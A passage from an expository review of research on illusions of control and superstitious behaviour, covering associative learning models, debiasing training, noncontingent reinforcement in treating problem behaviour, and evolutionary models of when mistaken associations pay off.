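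But the objection doesn't apply to the wider literature. Venkatesh and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 75 studies by Moore and Fresco (2012), in which depressed people overestimated their control by 0.53 standard deviations and non-depressed people by 0.60. On average, then, mood makes very little difference, though depressive realism may exist under narrow conditions, as Alloy maintains.

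### How the Rescorla-Wagner rule divides credit

In 1972, Robert Rescorla, whose experiments had shown that rats' fear depends on contingency, and Allan Wagner published a learning rule that can produce an illusion of control without any wish to be in control. A learner adds up how strongly everything present predicts the outcome, compares the total with what actually happens, and adjusts:

$$\text{change in } V = \alpha\,(\lambda - V_{\text{total}})$$

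Here $V$ is the strength of one cue, $V_{\text{total}}$ is the combined strength of all the cues present, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. $\lambda$ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The standard task has two cues, the action and the background, which is everything that stays the same from trial to trial.

Suppose someone acts on every trial, the action has no effect on the outcome, and both cues, the action and the background, have a learning rate of 0.1. At the first success, the learner expects 0 and gets 1, so both cues rise to 0.1. If the next trial is also a success, the total is now 0.2 and the error is 0.8, so both rise to 0.18. When 80 percent of trials succeed, the total settles around 0.8, where gains from successes balance losses from failures. The action and the background are always present together and change by the same amounts, so each settles near 0.4 and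 the action gets half the credit for the outcome.

Further trials of this kind will not correct the error, because the learner already predicts the outcome about as well as possible. The error is larger if the action stands out more than the background. If its learning rate were three times that of the background, the action would settle near 0.6.

On a trial without the action, only the background predicts success. The learner expects 0.4 but succeeds 80 percent of the time, so the background gains strength. When the learner next acts, the combined strength of the background and the action is above 0.8, and on average both lose some. These changes balance only when the background has reached 0.8 and the action has fallen to zero, which is correct because the action has no effect.

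How long this takes depends on how often the person refrains from acting. The table gives the action's average strength for a learner who starts at zero, with both learning rates at 0.1.

| Share of trials with the action | After 40 trials, 80% success | After 200 trials, 80% success | After 40 trials, 20% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
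| 50% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The rule therefore predicts both frequency effects, at least early in learning. It also predicts that people will attribute less of an outcome to their own action when there is another plausible cause. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* (Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2025) describes an experiment by Vadillo and colleagues in which people tried to stop flashes on a screen with a joystick that had no effect. Half of them sometimes also saw asterisks, which they knew would stop the flashes, and they rated the joystick as less effective than the other half did.

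The evidence on longer experience is less clear. According to the rule, the illusion should fade as long as people sometimes refrain from acting. In the experiment by Benvenuti and colleagues, people working alone mostly lost their belief that they had control after the first session. But Barreiro and colleagues also cite an experiment in which causal illusions persisted after extensive training, which the rule does not easily explain. Researchers are still testing models of this type. For example, the four experiments in *Predicting continuous outcomes* (2026) use patients whose recovery ranges from 0 to 100, because real recoveries are usually partial.

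### Motivation, weighting and inference

An older explanation is that people overestimate their control because it makes them feel better. If so, paying them to be accurate should reduce the overestimation. Vinas and colleagues offered some participants up to £2, on top of a £1 fee, and deducted two pence for every point by which their rating of the useless drug exceeded zero. The offer made no detectable difference, whether participants heard about it before treating any patients or just before giving their rating. In one experiment, the data were 6.4 times as likely if the money had no effect as if it had one; in the other, they were 4.8 times as likely. In the thesis *Depressed and Nondepressed Students*, Tang found that payment made nondepressed students more accurate at first, but they soon went back to overestimating.

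People also develop causal illusions about events they aren't trying to control. Barreiro's participants only read about patients who had or had not taken a drug, and still rated the useless drug at around 50 out of 100. In 2014, Ion Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo paired people who acted with others who only watched the same events. The more often the first person acted, the stronger the illusion was in both people. A wish for control may still lead people to act more often, but it doesn't seem necessary for the illusion.

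Another possibility is that people give too much weight to what happens when the supposed cause is present. Barreiro and colleagues asked participants how important it was to know the recovery rate with the drug and the rate without it. Those who gave more importance to the first rate tended to rate the drug higher (r = 0.33 in one experiment and 0.25 in the other). But on average, participants scored the first rate only four or five points out of 100 more important than the second, which seems too small a difference to explain drug ratings near 50. However, people may not know how they weigh evidence, and some may have adjusted their answers to fit a conclusion they had already reached.

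The participants may also have been reasoning sensibly from what they knew. Peter Lovibond and colleagues pointed out that experimenters rarely tell participants why some patients get the drug. If doctors give it to the sickest patients, and those patients recover as often as everyone else, the drug probably works.

Barreiro and colleagues tested this idea by telling half of their 260 participants that a coin toss decided which patients got the drug, and showing them each toss. This group rated the drug 54.5 on average, and the others rated it 52.5. In a second experiment, participants who were told about the coin also read why random assignment matters and had to answer a question about its purpose correctly before continuing. They rated the drug 50.5, and the others rated it 48.0. People evidently weren't overrating the drug just because nobody had told them the assignment was random, though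 they may have understood the principle without applying it.

The coin toss doesn't rule out a related explanation, that participants saw too few patients to be sure whether the drug worked. In these experiments, 18 of 24 patients recovered with the drug and 18 of 24 without it. A drug that cured half of the patients who would otherwise have stayed ill should have produced about 21 recoveries. The shortfall of three is little more than one standard error for two groups of this size, so participants could still reasonably think the drug might work. If only 6 of 24 had recovered without it, the same drug should have produced 15 recoveries, and seeing 6 again would have been strong evidence against it. Limited data can therefore explain part of the effect of outcome frequency.

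That uncertainty should shrink as people see more patients, so the persistence of the illusion after long training also counts against this explanation. The rating scale may also inflate the results. When the right answer is 0 on a scale from 0 to 100, people can only err upward, and Vinas and colleagues note that ratings are lower on scales from −100 to 100.

### Training against the illusion

If people overrate a treatment because they rarely see what happens without it, teaching them to check should reduce this illusion. Vinas and colleagues told some participants to find out whether the drug worked, warned them about the illusion, and explained that they needed to compare recovery with and without the drug. These instructions reduced the illusion (η² = 0.037, or about 4 percent of the variation in ratings), apparently because people treated fewer patients. The reduction was clear only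 among those with a plentiful budget, who used the drug the most when they weren't given the instructions.

In *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013) developed a workshop that first fools students and then explains how. In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024) tested a version of it with 1,668 pupils in 40 Spanish schools. An instructor gave the pupils a metal ring that supposedly improved their physical and mental abilities, then had them do puzzles and exercises while wearing it. About 90 percent said it worked at least a little. The instructor then revealed the trick and taught them to compare results with and without a treatment, keeping everything else the same.

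Pupils who had taken the workshop rated a useless drug lower than pupils who had attended an astronomy workshop instead. They also gave the drug to 53 percent of patients, compared with 66 percent in the astronomy group. The two groups gave similar ratings to a drug that did work, so the first group had not simply learned to doubt everything.

Martínez and colleagues report an effect of d = 0.48, but their test statistics suggest that this is a rank-biserial correlation. If so, a randomly chosen trained pupil would have a lower rating than a randomly chosen untrained pupil about 74 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

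Six months later, the researchers tested 353 pupils from ten of the schools with a new story about injections that might make hostile aliens harmless. The effect had fallen to 0.27, which corresponds to about 63 percent. This is good evidence that some of the training lasts and carries over to a new subject, although the pupils still faced the same kind of task.

It is less certain that such training changes what people believe or do elsewhere. *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* (2018) raises the concern that the original workshop was too similar to the test that followed it, and reports that a version for undergraduates also weakened some paranormal beliefs. Gambling may be harder to change. Clark and Wohl describe a statistics course that taught the mathematics of gambling and warned about its dangers. The students did better on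 a test at the end of term, but what they learned did not change how they gambled.

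## Free rewards in the treatment of problem behavior

Therapists use free rewards to reduce self-injury, aggression and other dangerous behavior, mostly in people with developmental disabilities. If a woman hits her head because people then come and talk to her, the therapist talks to her at set times, whether or not she has just hit herself. Behavior analysts call this treatment noncontingent reinforcement (NCR).

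If Skinner was right about his pigeons, free attention could accidentally strengthen a person's hitting, because some of it will come just after a blow. Ingvarsson and Fernandez retell a story about a behavior analyst who heard talks on noncontingent reinforcement (NCR) at a 1997 convention and called the approach unrealistic, probably with Skinner's experiment in mind. The treatment has since worked for most people, although free rewards seem to have maintained problem behavior in a few cases.

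### From constant access to five-minute waits

Before treatment, therapists use a functional analysis to find out what maintains the behavior. They reward it differently in each of several short conditions. In *Variable-Time Reinforcement Schedules in the Treatment of Socially Maintained Problem Behavior*, Van Camp, Lerman and colleagues (2000) did this with Rachel, a 21-year-old woman who hit herself and other people. Each hit earned her 20 seconds of attention, toys, or rest from a task, depending on the condition. She hit most often, 3.5 times a minute, when hitting got her toys, and 2.0 times a minute when it got her a break.

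The therapist then gives the same reward at set times and usually stops giving it for the problem behavior. At first, Rachel had her toys for the whole session. The therapist then took them away for an average of 10 seconds in each minute, then 20, and so on. As long as she rarely hit, the therapist lengthened the waits, aiming to give her the toys for 20 seconds about every five minutes.

Timothy Vollmer and colleagues had developed this way of thinning the schedule in 1993 with three women who injured themselves to get attention. Free attention reduced self-injury in all three, as did differential reinforcement of other behavior (DRO), in which attention came only after a period without self-injury. But the women received more attention on the free schedule and had fewer of the outbursts that often occur when a behavior is no longer rewarded.

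### How well the treatment works

In 2015, Richman and colleagues combined single-case studies of free rewards, which compare a person's behavior with and without the treatment. They found a large reduction in problem behavior (d = −1.58). Taken at face value, this means the average session with treatment had less problem behavior than about 94 percent of sessions without it. The true effect may be smaller, because researchers are more likely to publish a case in which the treatment worked.

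*Noncontingent reinforcement for the treatment of severe problem behavior* (Phillips et al., 2017) reduced this bias by reporting 27 consecutive applications of NCR, whatever the outcome. The treatment worked in 14 of 15 applications when other people had been rewarding the problem behavior, for example with attention or a break. It was less reliable when the behavior seemed to provide its own reward, such as a pleasant sensation. Therapists had to add something else to the treatment in five of those nine cases, perhaps because they can't withhold the sensation that self-injury produces the way they can withhold attention.

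Most of this evidence comes from trained therapists working with one person at a time. *Applying Standards of Effectiveness to Noncontingent Reinforcement* (2021) raises the concern that the treatment has less support in ordinary settings, where a parent or teacher has other duties.

### Aggression just before the magazines

The clearest clinical case of apparent accidental reinforcement comes from a 1997 paper by Vollmer, Ringdahl, Roane and Marcus, about a client who became aggressive to get magazines. *An Evaluation of the Effects of Fixed-Time Schedules on Response Maintenance* (Payne, 2013) recounts that constant access to magazines cut the aggression to zero. The aggression came back when the therapists switched to delivering magazines once a minute (a fixed-time, or FT, 1-minute schedule).

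According to Van Camp and colleagues, the client's aggression often occurred in the 10 seconds before a magazine was due, so the magazine arrived soon after it. The therapists then added an omission rule, withholding the magazine if the client was aggressive when it was due, and this reduced the aggression. Phillips and colleagues say that researchers have rarely reported accidental reinforcement in treatment, and that it reversed quickly when therapists withheld deliveries that would have come within a few seconds of problem behavior.

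The timing of the aggression is weak evidence by itself. If aggressive acts occur at random at an average rate of $r$ per second, some will come just before a delivery by chance:

$$P(\text{at least one act in the last 10 seconds}) = 1 - e^{-10r}$$

For someone who is aggressive six times a minute, this probability is 63 percent. Aggression may also have been more common late in the minute because by then the client had gone the longest without magazines.

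The omission rule is better evidence, but like the changeover delay in Catania and Cutts's button experiment, it changed two things at once. Magazines no longer followed aggression, and the client now lost a magazine for being aggressive.

Briefly delaying the reward would be a fairer test, because the client would lose only a few seconds. Some therapists already do this as a precaution. In *A Retrospective Consecutive Controlled Case Series Analysis of the Assessment and Treatment* (2024), a study of children with autism who ran away from their caregivers, therapists delayed free rewards by five seconds if a child ran off. They used the delay in every treatment with free rewards, so the results can't show whether it was needed.

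### Why such cases are rare

Accidental reinforcement has few opportunities to occur in clinical treatment. Van Camp and colleagues point out that laboratory experiments typically deliver free food at the rate the animal had been earning it, and then keep the schedule unchanged. The animal may not notice that the food is now free, and food can continue to follow the behavior by chance for many sessions. Therapists usually start by giving rewards much more often, and lengthen the waits only once the problem behavior has become less common.

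Roger, a 13-year-old in the same study, was aggressive about 1.5 times a minute before treatment, and the goal was to reduce this to 0.3. By a rough calculation, if a therapist had started with one free reward a minute, about 15 of Roger's roughly 90 aggressive acts an hour would have been followed by a reward within 10 seconds. At 0.3 acts a minute, with a reward every five minutes, this would happen less than once an hour. The success of NCR is therefore only a weak test of what frequent chance pairings would do.

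Delivering rewards at unpredictable times might also make accidental pairings of behavior and reward less frequent. Animals on a fixed schedule often respond faster as the time for food approaches, so food is likely to follow a response. Van Camp and colleagues compared fixed-time (FT) and variable-time (VT) schedules with Roger and Rachel and found that both reduced problem behavior. This result is useful because caregivers can rarely keep to an exact schedule.

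### Free rewards at the old rate

Behavior tends to last longer when free rewards come as often as earned ones did. In *Fixed-time schedule effects as a function of baseline reinforcement rate*, Ringdahl, Vollmer and colleagues (2001) first rewarded people for an arbitrary response. They then gave free rewards at about the same rate, six times that rate, or one-sixth of it. The response became less frequent in every case, but declined least when the rate stayed about the same.

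Ringdahl and colleagues searched their records for accidental pairings, and Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite the study as a possible example of accidental reinforcement. But people may also have kept responding because they hadn't noticed the rule change, which is harder to detect when rewards keep coming at the same rate.

A 2001 experiment by Dozier and colleagues makes it less likely that accidental pairing alone explains why responding persists. According to Payne, responding persisted when free rewards came at the old rate or half as often, but not when they came twice as often. Chance pairings should have been most common at the highest rate. Payne suggests that people noticed the change more easily at that rate because more rewards arrived when they had not responded. They may also have had enough of the reward. In a 1998 experiment by Carr and colleagues, large free portions of food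 reduced responding the most, while small ones left it near its earlier level.

Free rewards can help keep a behavior going. Payne cites a 2003 experiment by Thompson and colleagues in which several people kept responding when rewards were free but responded less when the rewards stopped. Accidental reinforcement could explain this. So could stimulus control, in which people respond because they are in a situation where responding used to be rewarded.

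Payne tested both explanations with children who received tokens. Payne added delays of three or six seconds to the free schedule to test accidental reinforcement, and varied the therapist, the setting and the tokens to test stimulus control. Stimulus control was the more likely explanation for some of the children. Others stopped responding when the tokens were free, but kept responding if they earned just one token during the session. Similarly, Neuringer found that pigeons that had earned only three meals kept pecking when food became free.

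### Attention that would have come anyway

In everyday care, attention may follow problem behavior because caregivers are responding to it, or because they give a lot of attention anyway. Telling caregivers to ignore self-injury will achieve little if their attention doesn't depend on it.

In *Identifying Possible Contingencies During Descriptive Analyses of Severe Behavior Disorders*, Vollmer, Borrero and colleagues (2001) observed 11 people with developmental disabilities interacting with their usual caregivers in hospital therapy rooms. The researchers compared how likely attention, a break or access to materials was after problem behavior with how likely each was in general.

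If a caregiver gives attention within 10 seconds of half of a child's blows to their own head, but also in half of all 10-second periods, ΔP is zero.

Comparing attention after problem behavior with the overall rate of attention understates a real contingency, because the overall rate includes the periods after problem behavior. If those periods make up a proportion $p$ of the record, then:

$$P(\text{attention} \mid \text{behavior}) - P(\text{attention}) = (1-p)\,\Delta P$$

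If a child's blows precede half of all the periods, the difference is only half of ΔP. An observer can get the full ΔP by using only the periods that no blow precedes for comparison.

*Direct Observation of the Behaviour of Females with Rett Syndrome* looks at self-injury before and after adult attention. (Rett syndrome is a genetic disorder that severely affects speech and hand use.) There were seven such comparisons for six participants. In three, self-injury was above its usual level both before and after the attention, or below it both times, so there was no clear sign that either affected the other. This could happen if a child tends to hit herself while being dressed, when an adult is paying attention to her anyway. In the other four comparisons, self-injury and attention appeared to be related.

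A record like this can suggest what maintains a behavior, but testing that requires changing the contingency between the behavior and the reward. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite a 2002 experiment by Borrero and colleagues in which rewards still followed a response but were just as likely without it. This arrangement could suppress the response, as it had in Hammond's experiment with animals.

### Why free rewards reduce problem behavior

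Free rewards may reduce problem behavior through satiation, since people who already have plenty of attention have little reason to hurt themselves to get more. They may also work through extinction, since the problem behavior usually stops producing the reward once treatment begins.

Researchers can tell satiation from extinction by stopping the free rewards. If satiation was suppressing the problem behavior, the behavior should return as the person starts to miss the reward. If extinction had weakened the behavior, it should stay low. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that Kahng and colleagues found both patterns in different people, so each explanation is probably right in some cases.

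Neither extinction nor satiation explains why treatment also works with rewards unrelated to the problem behavior. Lomas and colleagues worked with three boys who used problem behavior to escape instructions. During treatment, the behavior still earned them a 20-second break, but they also got a favorite food and brief praise every 15 seconds. Problem behavior declined in all three, and they followed instructions more often. Extinction cannot explain this because the breaks continued, and satiation cannot because food does not satisfy a wish for a break. The food might, however, have made the instructions less unpleasant and so reduced that wish.

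Other studies have found results similar to those for Lomas's boys. In the applications that Phillips and colleagues reported, unrelated rewards were as effective as the reward that had maintained the behavior. Richman and colleagues found them only slightly less effective. The type of reward accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in problem behavior, which suggests that the original reward has some advantage.

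A third explanation is that free rewards compete with problem behavior. Richard Herrnstein's matching law predicts how much of a behavior to expect from its share of all the rewards available:

$$B = k\,\frac{R}{R + R_e}$$

Here $B$ is the rate of the problem behavior, $k$ is its highest possible rate, $R$ is the rate of rewards it earns and $R_e$ is the rate of all other rewards. Suppose a boy's problem behavior earns one break a minute, and he gets one other reward a minute. The behavior should then occur at half its maximum rate. Adding four free rewards a minute, the rate at which Lomas's boys got food, should reduce it to one-sixth of the maximum.

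The equation treats all rewards as interchangeable, which would explain why unrelated rewards work. Therapists already test for items that compete well with problem behavior, often while the behavior still produces its usual reward. In 10 of 14 such tests for socially maintained behavior in *Recent developments and future directions for competing stimulus assessments* (2026), the behavior produced that reward every time it occurred.

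The equation doesn't specify what people do instead. Fisher and colleagues found that problem behavior was rare while people had the free reward and more common while they waited for the next one, so using the reward may keep them busy. This explanation is plausible for a toy but less convincing for a bite of food every 15 seconds, which takes only a few seconds to eat.

Accidental reinforcement might be the missing explanation, if the food tends to arrive while a boy is following instructions and strengthens that behavior instead. Newman and colleagues suggested this in their study. But Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that researchers who checked for such a contingency found no evidence of one. Problem behavior also often falls as soon as treatment starts, before chance pairings could have strengthened another behavior. In Rey's experiments with students, other behavior increased only briefly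 and unreliably.

Ingvarsson and Fernandez prefer induction as an explanation, in which the reward itself brings on certain behavior. A child who has often received food while cooperating might cooperate more when food appears. They cite an experiment in which giving food at the start of each task increased cooperation, even though problem behavior still ended the task.

Induction also has a problem. If attention brings on whatever behavior used to go with it, free attention should sometimes bring on self-injury. Ingvarsson and Fernandez suggest that it may instead bring on milder behavior that also used to get attention, and that researchers have missed this because they record only severe behavior. This could be true, but so far the explanation for the missing effect relies on behavior that researchers mostly did not measure. Competition has stronger support, and it allows satiation and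 extinction to contribute when the free reward is the one that maintained the behavior.

### Behavior that researchers do not record

A few studies have recorded other behaviors besides the one being treated. *The Effects of Fixed-Time Reinforcement Schedules on Functional Response Classes* (Heinicke, 2011) examined several responses that earned the same reward, then used free rewards to treat only one of them. The others generally declined as well. *Understanding Self-Restraint in Neurodevelopmental Conditions* (2025) describes an experiment that recorded both self-injury and self-restraint (restricting one's own movements, for example by wrapping one's arms in clothing). Free attention brought both close to zero.

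These studies are reassuring about related problem behavior, but the researchers were not looking for new rituals like those Skinner described. Ingvarsson and Fernandez know of no applied study in which NCR produced one. They also note that applied researchers have recorded only a few kinds of behavior, chosen in advance. A therapist would probably notice if a client began turning in circles before every delivery, but could more easily miss a small gesture, especially in someone who already made many repetitive movements.

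Ingvarsson and Fernandez recommend recording everything a client does during treatment, as researchers have done with pigeons. If a new behavior increased, therapists could delay the free reward whenever that behavior occurred, to test whether the reward was eliciting it.

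## Models of when mistaken associations are worth having

A learner that never acted on a coincidence would avoid false associations but miss many true ones. Several evolutionary biologists have argued that learning quickly enough to be useful means forming some superstitions. Their models compare what an animal loses by responding to something irrelevant with what it loses by ignoring something that matters.

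### Fleeing from a rustle

Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. Let $p$ be the probability that a predator made it, $b$ the loss the animal avoids by fleeing from a real predator, and $c$ the cost of fleeing. On average, fleeing pays when:

$$p\,b > c$$

In an example with invented numbers, a rustle means a predator 2 percent of the time, and an animal loses 1,000 units if it is caught and 5 if it flees. If it stays put, it loses an average of 20 units per rustle, four times the loss from fleeing. It should therefore flee every time unless predators cause fewer than one rustle in 200. At the 2 percent rate, 980 of every 1,000 escapes are unnecessary.

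This animal could know that 98 percent of rustles are harmless and still flee from all of them. McKay and Efferson make a similar point about error management theory, which holds that evolution favors biased judgment when one kind of error regularly does more harm than the other. This difference in harm can make behavior cautious even if beliefs are accurate, so needless flights are not evidence of a false belief.

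The inequality also can't justify responding to a sign that never predicts anything, because when $p$ is zero, the left side is zero however large the benefit. A model of superstition therefore has to include a reason why the learner can't tell that $p$ is zero.

### How much evidence to demand

Jan Beck and Wolfgang Forstmeier explain superstition by the limited evidence available to learners. In *Superstition and Belief as Inevitable By-Products of an Adaptive Learning Strategy* (2007), they compare a learning animal to a scientist who has to decide whether a pattern could be due to chance. A lenient standard produces more false alarms, which they equate with superstition, while a strict one produces more misses, which they equate with ignorance. With a fixed amount of evidence, the learner can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other.

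Their model is verbal, but its main condition is easy to write down. The learner should treat an association as real when:

$$P(\text{real}) \times \text{cost of a miss} > P(\text{not real}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

Both probabilities depend on what the learner has just observed and what it knew before. Suppose an animal falls ill after eating an unfamiliar plant. Suppose also that poisonous plants cause illness 80 percent of the time, and that illness follows 10 percent of harmless meals for other reasons. If one unfamiliar plant in 20 is poisonous, the illness raises the probability that this one is poisonous from 5 to about 30 percent.

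Suppose an animal has evidence that a plant is 30 percent likely to be poisonous. If eating a poisonous plant again would do 50 units of harm and giving up a harmless one would do 5, the animal should avoid the plant, because the expected harm is 15 from eating it and 3.5 from avoiding it. About 70 percent of the plants it rejects on such evidence will be harmless.

Now suppose a light was flashing during the meal, and the animal initially sees only a 0.1 percent chance that such lights cause illness. The same illness raises that probability to just 0.8 percent. With the same costs, the animal should ignore the light.

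Natural selection could supply this kind of prior knowledge. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) notes that in nature, taste is far more likely than light or sound to be related to the cause of an illness. It also cites an experiment in which researchers changed how reliably different stimuli predicted outcomes for fruit flies. After 40 generations, the flies had evolved greater sensitivity to the more reliable stimulus. The experiment is good evidence that selection can shape a learning rule, but it concerns which associations flies learn easily, not how many false ones they form.

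Beck and Forstmeier's title describes superstition as "inevitable" only in the sense that any learner that acts on limited evidence will sometimes be wrong. The model doesn't specify how often, or how long a mistake should last. More observations reduce both false associations and missed real ones, so the model fits an aversion formed after one illness much better than a ritual that survives hundreds of meals.

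### Signs that an animal cannot tell apart

In *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (2009), Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko started from the inequality $pb > c$ and concluded that incorrect responses should be most common when the probability of a real association is low to moderate, because strong associations are rarely wrong and very weak ones are rarely worth acting on. In the rustle example, an animal that responds to a sign with $p = 0.9$ is wrong one time in ten. If $p$ is just above the threshold of 0.005, the animal is wrong more than 99 percent of the time but should still respond.

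They then considered animals that face several signs and can't work out a separate probability for each. Suppose predators rustle the grass, but only the wind rustles the trees. An animal that can't distinguish the two sounds has to flee from both or neither. If a proportion $f$ of all rustles come from the grass, fleeing from both pays when:

$$f\,p\,b > c$$

If half of the rustles come from the grass, the animal should flee from rustles in both the grass and the trees, even though a rustling tree never means danger. It should ignore both only if less than a quarter of rustles come from the grass. Similarly, someone who recovers after taking two herbs together may sensibly keep taking both, although only one of them works.

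This goes further than the original inequality, because selection can favor responding to something that is never a cause. But the result depends on how hard it is to tell the signs apart. When half of the rustles come from trees, needless flights lower the payoff by an average of 2.5 per rustle, so better hearing would be worth having if it lowered the payoff by less than that. To apply the model to a real superstition, a researcher would need evidence that the animal can't make the distinction, or that learning to make it would lower the payoff more than the mistakes do.

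### When to stop testing

A learner can often find out whether an action works by not doing it, but that may be risky. Kevin Abbott and Tom Sherratt analyzed this problem in *The evolution of superstition through optimal use of incomplete information* (2011). They used a "two-armed bandit", an imaginary slot machine with two levers. *Evolution of superstition* (2011), a blog post by a colleague of theirs, gives the example of a player who knows that one lever returns 30 cents for a 25-cent bet and knows nothing about the other. The player can exploit the familiar lever or explore the unfamiliar one.

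Abbott and Sherratt's simulated players began with some degree of belief about the levers and revised it as they played. According to the blog post, choosing the less profitable lever counted as superstition in the simulations. Taken literally, that definition would include ignoring a remedy that works, which most people would not call superstitious.

A simpler case shows why even an ideal learner may stop testing. Someone performs a ritual that costs $c$ each time and thinks there is a probability $h$ that skipping it would bring a loss of $L$. If skipping the ritual once would settle the matter, and $n$ occasions remain, the test is worthwhile when:

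$$(1-h)\,n\,c > h\,(L - c)$$

The left side is the expected saving if the ritual proves useless, and the right side is the expected loss from finding out that it was needed. With $c = 1$, $L = 1{,}000$ and $h = 0.05$, the test is worthwhile only if at least 53 occasions remain. Someone with 30 left should keep performing a ritual they think is 95 percent likely to be useless. In reality, outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so a single test is rarely conclusive and the expected loss from testing is larger than this calculation suggests.

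Abbott and Sherratt likewise found that superstition was more likely when the act had little downside compared with its apparent benefit, and when the player already believed in it. The effect of having more opportunities to learn depended on the player's initial belief. Inside Science gives the example of a lucky charm. Repeated use tends to convince believers that the charm doesn't work, but a doubter with many opportunities may come to believe in it. One plausible reason is that a doubter with few opportunities would never try the charm, while one with many can risk trying it and may then have a run of luck.

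Caution can be especially hard to unlearn. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (2015) presents a model in which individuals who are too anxious avoid situations that would prove safe, while those who are too careless keep getting feedback. Some individuals therefore stay too anxious after unlucky early experiences, even if everyone learns as well as possible. People who always take a useless remedy similarly never see what happens without it.

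The risk of losing a meal by testing a ritual does less to explain why a pigeon keeps it up. Suppose the effort of a turn is equivalent to 1 percent of the value of a meal, and the bird puts the chance that food depends on turning at 50 percent. Skipping one turn as a test is worthwhile if more than 99 meals remain, which is two or three days of feeding at the 40 meals a day that Timberlake and Lucas used. If a turn took a tenth of that effort, the bird would need about 25 days of meals ahead of it. On this account, a ritual that takes almost no effort could last a long time, but the 10,000 hops that Skinner's bird made without food probably took more effort than that.

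### A useful rule and a useless habit

In the models, a learner that makes some false associations can do better than one that makes none, though any particular false association need not be helpful. Running from a rustling tree lowers the animal's payoff by 5 and gains it nothing. The rule that makes it run is worth having because it also makes the animal run from rustling grass, but the animal would do better still if it ran only from the grass.

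The mathematician Marc Mangel told Inside Science that adaptive learning mechanisms "can be leading us to places we shouldn't go." Wilkinson and Sherratt (2019), in *The evolutionary background to (mis)understanding an uncertain world*, likewise describe superstitions as a by-product of adaptive learning. But they also suggest that superstitious behavior can itself be a smart strategy, which blurs the distinction between by-product and strategy. Given what the learner knows, it may be smart to keep performing an act that might work, but if the act does nothing, the effort is still wasted.

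Some researchers argue that superstitions themselves are useful. Killeen told Inside Science that the bandit model left out the fact that it feels good to be in control. *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* suggests that superstitions about rain probably helped early farmers persist with their crops. This is possible, but confirming it would require historical evidence that farmers with rain rituals persisted longer than those without them.

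The experimental evidence for such benefits is mixed. Scientific American's *Why Do Superstitions Persist among Seemingly Rational People?* describes a 2018 experiment in which people felt less anxious during a stressful task if they had a pen that was supposedly lucky for others. It also reports a 2010 finding that lucky charms improved performance at tasks including golf. But in two later, larger replications of the golf experiment, people who were told their ball was lucky did almost exactly as well as everyone else. None of the three models depends on superstition comforting people or improving their performance.

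### Choosing the costs to fit

A serious weakness of these models is that they can explain almost any error after the fact. If an animal flees from rustles, a researcher can assume that being caught is a loss of 1,000 and fleeing a loss of 5, but if it ignores them, the researcher can assume that fleeing is a loss of more than 20. The inequality fits either behavior unless someone measures the losses separately.

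Even a model with realistic costs would show only how superstition could have evolved. Menon, in a blog post about Foster and Kokko's model, objects that the existence of superstitious people doesn't show that an optimal strategy made them so. He adds that superstitions would change the conditions under which they evolve, whereas the model holds the payoffs fixed. A project description from the Austrian research institute KLI concedes that nobody can currently know how superstition actually evolved.

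Still, one prediction of the models doesn't require exact values for the harm each error does. People should make an error more often when it becomes less harmful relative to the alternative. Efferson, McKay and Fehr tested this with 670 people in Zurich in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (2020). In each round, a die roll determined a hidden state, which was red a third of the time and blue the rest. Each participant got a private hint that was right 60 percent of the time, then guessed the color.

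In some sessions, both errors cost the same. In others, wrongly guessing blue cost 12 Swiss francs compared with a correct guess, and wrongly guessing red cost 6. The unequal costs raised the share of red guesses from 16.9 to 58.8 percent.

Participants adjusted their guesses to the unequal penalties by about the right amount. A red hint raises the probability of red from 33 to 43 percent. When both errors are penalized equally, participants should guess blue whatever the hint. With the unequal penalties, they should guess red whenever its probability is above a third, so they should follow the hint. Someone using only the private hint would then guess red about 47 percent of the time, rather than never. Participants guessed red somewhat too often in both cases.

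Efferson and colleagues also tested whether people have an evolved tendency to suspect unseen agents. In some sessions, the instructions described the payoffs in the red state as rewards and punishments, to suggest that someone was handing them out. This wording had no detectable effect on guesses, though it may have been too mild to trigger such a tendency.

Their model suggests why a modest bias might leave little trace. Suppose the state is blue, people expect hints to be right with probability $q$, and a bias lowers the actual accuracy of the hints they perceive by $\alpha$. Their belief in red, $p$, then tends to grow only if:

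$$p < \frac{\alpha}{2q - 1}$$

If people expect hints to be 90 percent accurate but bias reduces this to 80 percent, their mistaken belief in red tends to grow only while they give it less than a one in eight chance. Above that, it tends to fall toward the truth. If they expect 60 percent accuracy and bias reduces it to 40 percent, their belief always tends to move away from the truth. Biases should therefore do the most damage where people already consider the evidence poor.

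Johnson (2013), in a review of error management, argues that humans would have needed biases to behave adaptively. The argument is more convincing for reflexes than for beliefs. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* distinguishes cases in which detecting something leads to one fixed response from cases in which the response can vary. A cockroach flees from the gust of air made by a striking toad's head, and fleeing too readily does little harm because the roach uses the gust only for escaping. A person's belief about what causes an illness may guide many decisions, and mistakes in some do more harm than in others, so a bias that helps with one decision could hurt with another.

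The Zurich experiment varied costs but didn't measure superstition, since the participants knew the odds and had no reason to think their guesses influenced the die. Killeen's experiment with pigeons comes closer to measuring it, because the payoffs affected how often the birds indicated that they had caused an event. So does the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, in which people who thought money was tight used a useless drug less and rated it as less effective.

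Neither experiment tests the prediction about when to stop exploring. The task in *The Development of Superstitions in Uncontrollable Environment* (Lu, Teng and Zhang, 2024), which people explored freely but could not control, might be a suitable starting point. Researchers could charge a fee for each action and vary the number of rounds to check whether useless habits last longest when the fee is low and people have few rounds to test them.

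### Teaching and copying

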